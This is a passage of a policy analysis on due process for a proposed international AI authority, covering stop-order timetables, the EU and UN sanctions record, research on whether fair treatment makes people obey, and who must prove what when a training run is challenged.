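| World Bank debarment | Suspension, usually with the notice | 90 days to appeal | About 10 months from the appeal |
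| EU competition fine | After the company has replied | At least 4 weeks | Nearly 13 years before Intel's original fine fell |
| EU AI Act order restricting a model | After comments, unless urgent | At least 10 working days | No case yet |
| Olympic sports dispute | Often before a hearing | Varies | About 24 hours |
| Chemical weapons clarification | No sanction at this stage | 10 days | No fixed limit |
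| Aviation dispute between states | An appeal normally suspends the decision | 60 days to appeal | Two years in the Qatar case, on jurisdiction alone |
| Task Force grey list | After at least a year to improve, in a normal case | Comments before the listing | No outside review |
| Urgent WTO complaint | Ban stays in force | 20 days of consultations | Three months for the panel, on paper |
| Draft AI treaty, accusation against a state | After a finding by the council | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | No deadline |
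| Draft AI treaty, pause of a run | At once | None | No limit |

The aviation and strip-mining procedures are the closest models for a stop order, but a review of an AI model's danger may take longer than five days. METR's investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They went back twice, partly to get a more complete set of records, and their last visit ended 18 days after the first began. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of one agent. The timetable below therefore allows more time for disputes over danger than over a computation count.

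It also borrows from the challenge inspections proposed by Scher and colleagues. In the 24 hours before inspectors enter a site, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. This makes it harder to remove chips or storage devices but would not stop someone from sending the weights over a network.

| Time after the order | Authority | Developer and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Sends the order and its grounds to the developer and the implementing state together | The developer saves a copy of the model, stops the run and preserves its logs |
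| Hour 24 | Hands over the evidence it can disclose and a summary of the rest | The developer gives inspectors access to the site |
| Hour 48 | Keeps the weights secure | Last moment for the developer to request an urgent review |
| Three days after the request | Shows the reviewer the count or test behind the order | The reviewer checks the count, decides whether the evidence of danger justifies a temporary halt, and upholds, narrows or lifts the order |
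| Day 21 | Submits results from a second laboratory, which has tested the saved copy | The reviewer hears both sides on the danger |
| Day 30 | Must have issued a final decision with reasons, or the order lapses | The developer may appeal |
| Day 60 | Carries out the tribunal's ruling | The tribunal decides the appeal and any compensation |

With the invented figures, a developer under a mistaken order would lose at most $100 million before the first ruling, and $60 million if it asked for the review immediately. If the reviewer missed the three-day deadline, the halt would end unless the authority's council voted to extend it once for five more days. The inspectors would stay even if the halt ended. The authority could not issue a second order on the same grounds without new evidence.

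## Does strong due process help or hinder enforcement against catastrophic AI risk?

Under the timetable above, a developer would get its first ruling within days of asking for one. Some people who fear a catastrophe would still say that due process rights weaken the authority, while many lawyers would say that it could not enforce its orders without them. Each argument has four premises, some much better than others.

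### The argument that it hinders

Review takes time. Cases at the General Court of the EU lasted 16 months on average in 2025, according to the court's statistics, with 404 nearly identical cases counted as one. But review delays enforcement only if the order stops applying in the meantime. EU sanctions stay in force when a sanctioned person sues, and judges mostly refuse requests to suspend them, according to *Russian Elites Challenge EU Sanctions*, published by the Polish research institute PISM. If an AI treaty worked the same way, a slow review would mostly harm the developer. The concern about delay is stronger for hearings held before an order, because the calculation in the previous section shows that a few days can matter.

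Rich firms will use every procedure available, as Intel has done against its 2009 fine. *Patterns of Implementation* (Cortright 2009) reports that officials in the United States and elsewhere worked hard to make sanctions decisions "litigation proof", and at times paid more attention to process than to compliance. The burden could be worse for an AI authority with few engineers, since the same engineers would have to count computation and defend their counts. Deadlines and page limits would help. But abolishing the hearing would not remove the rich firm's advantage. Anthropic met Commerce officials three days after a letter that offered it no hearing, and a small firm without such contacts would need the formal procedure more.

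Disclosing evidence to a sanctioned firm or state exposes the sources of that evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check that states keep to an AI agreement. Three use chip features or devices attached to chips, and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The technical methods still need a lot of research before they are hard to evade, while the others could start soon. In its first years, an authority would therefore depend heavily on the sources that disclosure endangers most.

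The rule in *ZZ* resolves most of the worry about exposing informants, except where the grounds alone would identify them. Governments might also respond by sharing less with the authority, which would never learn what they had withheld.

An authority enforcing a compute threshold doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe is coming, only that a training run exceeded the threshold. The treaty's drafters made the prediction about harm when they chose the number. The lack of any past catastrophe therefore need not prevent the authority from meeting a strict standard of proof. Baker and colleagues likewise say that inspectors can verify that a developer used fewer than a given number of operations, but someone else has to show that the limit prevents the harm. The lack of precedent is a much greater problem when a run breaks no published rule but alarms the inspectors. The authority would then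 have to predict harm from test results, and a strict standard could let a dangerous run continue.

### The argument that it helps

National courts can block orders issued without a hearing. The United Nations University warned in 2018 that UN sanctions without independent review might be at risk in almost 50 states, including three permanent members of the Security Council, because courts with jurisdiction there had already ruled on the issue. In April 2021 an EU court annulled the EU's version of the UN travel restrictions on Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former leader. American judges have also ruled against the government for denying companies a chance to respond, in *Ralls* and in one of Anthropic's cases. This check is weak in China, where courts rarely obstruct the government on security matters, and in any country whose government ignores its judges. Courts are slow even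 in Europe.

States may be more willing to join and stay in a regime that nobody can turn against them arbitrarily, but the record is mixed. The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body because it thought the judges had exceeded their powers, so a strong court can drive a powerful member away. The Financial Action Task Force gets wide cooperation without offering any appeal, because banks make defiance expensive. Due process probably does most to attract countries with large data centres but no seat on the authority's council. Canada, for example, might want a guarantee against a finding that served American or Chinese firms. This is a guess, since no state has had to decide whether to join such a regime for AI.

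The strongest of the four premises is that replies correct factual errors, because the developer has the logs and knows what its own engineers meant. About two-thirds of the cases decided through the UN Ombudsperson ended in removal from the sanctions list, which suggests that errors and outdated entries are common when nobody hears the other side. But a guilty firm can use its reply to mislead, so the authority needs inspectors who can check its claims.

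Requiring an authority to defend its reasons exposes pretexts, or at least weak cases. The EU's governments sanctioned the Russian businessman Mikhail Gutseriev for his ties to the Belarusian regime. Part of their evidence was that President Lukashenko's daughter-in-law had won a Russian music competition that Gutseriev ran. Lester (2026), in *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev’s February 2025 Belarus listing*, reports that the judges did not accept this as proof of current ties. If the EU had not had to defend its reasons, few outsiders would have known how weak some of them were.

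If an authority gives reasons only for the cases it brings, those reasons do not explain why it left others alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, made no findings of noncompliance against South Korea or Egypt. An AI authority would also have to explain its decisions not to act.

### What happened to EU sanctions after *Kadi*

The EU is the best place to look for damage from judicial review, because its courts have examined the facts behind sanctions for more than a decade. The General Court (2026) gives these figures for all the EU's sanctions programmes:

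| Sanctions cases | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 42 | 103 | 63 | 63 | 105 |
| Completed | 56 | 32 | 69 | 88 | 71 |

The number of new cases understates the number of legal challenges, because some people extend an existing case when the EU renews their listing instead of filing a new one. Of the 105 cases in 2025, 84 concerned sanctions connected with Russia's war against Ukraine. By April 2024 the EU had imposed such sanctions on 1,706 people and 419 entities (Euronews, 2024), so most of those listed have not sued.

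Some who did sue won. In April 2024 the General Court annulled listings of the bankers Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven. But on 4 June 2025 the same court rejected a challenge by Alfa-Bank, a large Russian private bank (Pingen 2025, *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia*), and dismissed a case brought by the businessman German Khan (Agence Europe, *EU General Court dismisses appeal of Russian businessman*).

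Winning in court did not always end the sanctions. The EU listed Dmitry Pumpyanskiy, a Russian steel manufacturer, in 2022, and he stepped down from his company. The court annulled his listing in June 2024, but the EU then reimposed the sanctions with revised justifications, European Interest's *Brussels has a sanctions problem* reports. In a later ruling, the judges found that the EU's governments had "not discharged the burden of proof" in the case against his wife, according to WorldECR (2025), and had been wrong to keep him on the list. In September 2025 the court annulled two more decisions against him. It ruled that the "mere fact" that he had held senior posts a year earlier was not enough to justify them, according to Euronews' *EU court annulled Council's Pumpyanskiy decision on eve of Russia sanctions rollover* (2025).

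Gutseriev gained even less from winning his case. The judgment struck down his February 2025 listing, but the EU had already listed him again in February 2026 on the same basis, so he remained under sanctions. This can happen easily because the EU generally renews its sanctions before the court can decide a challenge to them. Whoever reviews an AI authority's stop orders would therefore need the power to rule on their renewals too.

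An annulment also takes only the person who sued off the sanctions list. Tridimas explains in *Economic Sanctions, Procedural Rights and Judicial Scrutiny* that other people on the list in the *Kadi* case could not use the ruling to challenge their original listings, because they had missed the two-month deadline for suing.

The EU has kept adding names to its sanctions lists, which is good evidence that court review did not cripple its sanctions. By September 2025 it had adopted 18 packages against Russia and was discussing another, according to the Ljubljana Sanctions Conference's *Conference Proceedings from the Ljubljana 2025 Conference* (2025). Slovenia's foreign minister, Tanja Fajon, told the conference that the courts' work strengthened the legitimacy of EU sanctions, and that sanctions lose effect if the businesses applying them do not regard them as legitimate, though she has an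 interest in saying so.

This evidence is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, because the EU can put a businessman back on its sanctions list, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights have spread. The survival of a sanctions programme does not measure the chance of a single disastrous mistake, which is what matters for AI.

### Did fairer procedures make the UN list work better?

Errors on the UN's list of al-Qaeda and Taliban suspects hindered its enforcement. Cortright found that at least 16 of about 500 names belonged to dead people and another 15 probably did. Some entries lacked basic details such as a passport number. Border officials reported stopping only a few people, and all were cases of mistaken identity. American officials admitted that the evidence behind the first large rounds of listings was "weak".

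In 2008 the Security Council ordered a review of every name on the sanctions list, and its committee had examined all 488 by July 2010. *Due Process and Targeted Sanctions* (Eckert, Biersteker and colleagues, 2012) reports that the review removed 35 al-Qaeda names, as well as dead people and defunct organisations, and added detail about those who remained. Listed people who had died could not petition for removal, so much of this improvement came from the committee checking its own records. Regular reviews of its orders could therefore give an AI authority some of the accuracy that hearings provide.

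Eckert and colleagues also give the best evidence that due process can hinder enforcement. They write that the reviews and procedural changes took so much effort that they distracted the committee from prevention, and that the committee did little to help governments apply the sanctions or to adapt them as al-Qaeda changed. They had campaigned for fairer procedures, which makes the admission more credible. An AI authority could reduce this problem by giving reviews their own staff and budget.

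The evidence is less clear on whether unfair procedures made governments reluctant to propose names. A group of governments said in 2009 that they did, citing the fear of lawsuits at home and the difficulty of removing a name later. The sanctions committee for the Democratic Republic of the Congo took nearly three years to name anyone after the Council imposed sanctions on people who recruited child soldiers. But Cortright concluded that concern about due process was "not the primary cause" of poor compliance. Many governments lacked the laws or staff to freeze assets, and he suspected that some were using legal objections as an excuse for inaction.

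Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, counted 50 lawsuits challenging UN listings, all concluded between 2000 and 2023. The counter-terrorism list was the subject of 18 of the 19 that ended before the Ombudsperson began work in 2010, but none of the 13 that ended after 2017. Some courts now refuse to hear a case until the person has applied to the Ombudsperson.

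Biersteker and van den Herik see this as a sign that the office works and that courts accept it. That is a reasonable reading, although people with good cases may have left the list by then. The figures show that governments face fewer lawsuits over the list, but not that they propose more names or freeze more money, which enforcement requires.

### Do people obey authorities that treat them fairly?

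The American psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known source for the claim that fair procedures encourage compliance. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who regarded the police and courts as legitimate said they broke the law less often, and fair treatment affected that view more than favourable outcomes did. But the study relied on self-reports and covered everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting.

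In a 2017 review of the research, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that nobody had established that fairer treatment causes people to obey. Law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. A randomised trial by David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) gave stronger support. They trained police officers in fair treatment and sent them to high-crime streets in three American cities, where crime fell by about 14 per cent compared with streets that got ordinary extra patrols. Residents did not rate the police as more legitimate, though, so Tyler's explanation may not be the right one.

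Kristina Murphy (2004) surveyed about 2,300 Australians whom the tax office had accused of avoiding tax through investment schemes, a position closer to that of an accused developer. Those who felt unfairly treated trusted the office less and were more willing to resist it.

Tyler's finding may apply better to a large AI company's employees than to the company itself. The company's board and lawyers weigh what a violation would gain against the chance of punishment, and if they expect it to bring a decisive lead over rivals, a fair hearing is unlikely to dissuade them. An authority that relies on whistleblowers, however, needs engineers to believe that it will treat their employer and colleagues fairly, because those who think it biased may keep quiet.

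For states, the main objection comes from George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996). They argued that states usually comply with treaties because most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway, and that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement. A cap on AI training would be very demanding. Fair procedure might make a government less willing to withdraw from such a treaty, but it could not replace inspections and penalties.

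### Three purposes of due process

In *The power of process*, Hovell (2016) applies her three values of due process (accuracy, respect for the people affected and the public interest) to the Security Council's sanctions on individuals. For an AI authority, whether strong due process helps or hinders enforcement depends on which of these values is considered and on whether the target is a firm or a state.

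If the aim is accuracy, a hearing is valuable to the extent that it gives the authority new information. A firm can tell it a great deal about a disputed computation count or test result. A state accused of tolerating a secret training run may know less than the firm, and its most useful response may be to open the building to inspection. On this view, the authority could skip a hearing that would not change the outcome. The D.C. Circuit gave a similar reason for excusing the missing procedure in Anthropic's case.

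Under the dignity view, a person should have a chance to reply even if the reply won't change the outcome. A corporation has no dignity of its own, so its claim to a reply is weak. An engineer the authority accuses of hiding a training run, or a researcher it forbids to publish, has a much stronger claim. States have no dignity in this sense either, but sovereign equality supports a similar claim, since a government represents people who would bear the consequences of a finding against it.

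On the public-interest view, due process should let outsiders check the authority. A firm might be happy to settle in private, but other developers would not learn how the authority counts computation. When the authority sanctions a state, the public includes the other member states, which have to stop trade or chip sales at their own expense. They need to see that the finding was not made as a favour to the accused state's rival.

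The dignity view fits worst with urgent enforcement because it gives no reason to hurry or shorten a hearing. The other two views mostly support enforcement, although the public-interest view calls for publishing reasons that the authority might prefer to keep secret. *Between power and process* (2018), a review of Hovell's book, argues that binding court rulings remain an essential complement to such procedures. These rulings matter most for firms, since states have diplomats and perhaps a vote.

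### Who should have to prove what?

A treaty can require permission in advance, or it can ban certain conduct and punish it afterwards. Under a licence regime, the developer must satisfy the authority before it starts, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine in the United States. Under a prohibition, the authority must prove a breach. EU competition law puts that burden on the European Commission, although a company that defends a restrictive agreement by citing its benefits must prove them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval for mid-sized training runs and bans the largest.

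| | Licence | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case | The developer, that the run meets the conditions | The authority, that the run broke the rule |
| While they argue | The run has not started | The run continues unless the authority issues an interim measure |
| Who gains from delay | The authority, and the developer's competitors | The developer |
| Likely mistake when evidence is poor | A harmless run never starts | A dangerous run continues |

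A licence removes much of the conflict between fairness and speed, because a long hearing before a run starts does not expose anyone to the model. But nobody knows how to prove that a powerful model is safe in every use, so if the developer had to prove that, the authority could refuse any application it disliked. A fair regime would publish the tests in advance and require the developer to pass them. It would also need a deadline for the decision, written reasons for a refusal and an appeal, none of which Scher and colleagues provide for a refused run.

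A developer that trains in secret will not apply for a licence, so the authority also needs a prohibition. Violations would be hard to prove because the accused holds most of the evidence. One solution is to divide the burden of proof. The authority would first show, for example, that a building's chips and power use are consistent with a training run above the threshold, and the developer would then have to produce its logs or another explanation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a breach in itself. Treating refusal as a separate breach is fairer, because a firm may refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and the authority could punish the refusal without claiming to know what the firm did.

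The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. The UN Ombudsperson looks for a reasonable and credible basis, which is a lower standard than the World Bank's test of whether misconduct is more likely than not. An AI authority could use the lower standard for a halt of a few days and the higher one for a final order. Deleting a model should require still stronger proof, because nobody can reverse it.

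The standard of proof is also separate from the size of the risk, and confusing the two makes the problem of unprecedented harm look worse than it is. Suppose a treaty allowed the authority to stop any run with at least a 2 per cent chance of helping someone cause mass deaths. The authority would have to show that the chance was probably at least 2 per cent, not that mass deaths were more likely than not. It could do so with repeated tests, independent evaluators and evidence about how people might misuse the model. A developer could challenge the tests or the way the authority derived its estimate from the results. If no test could yet measure the danger, the two sides would have only competing expert guesses, and whichever side bore the burden of proof would usually lose.
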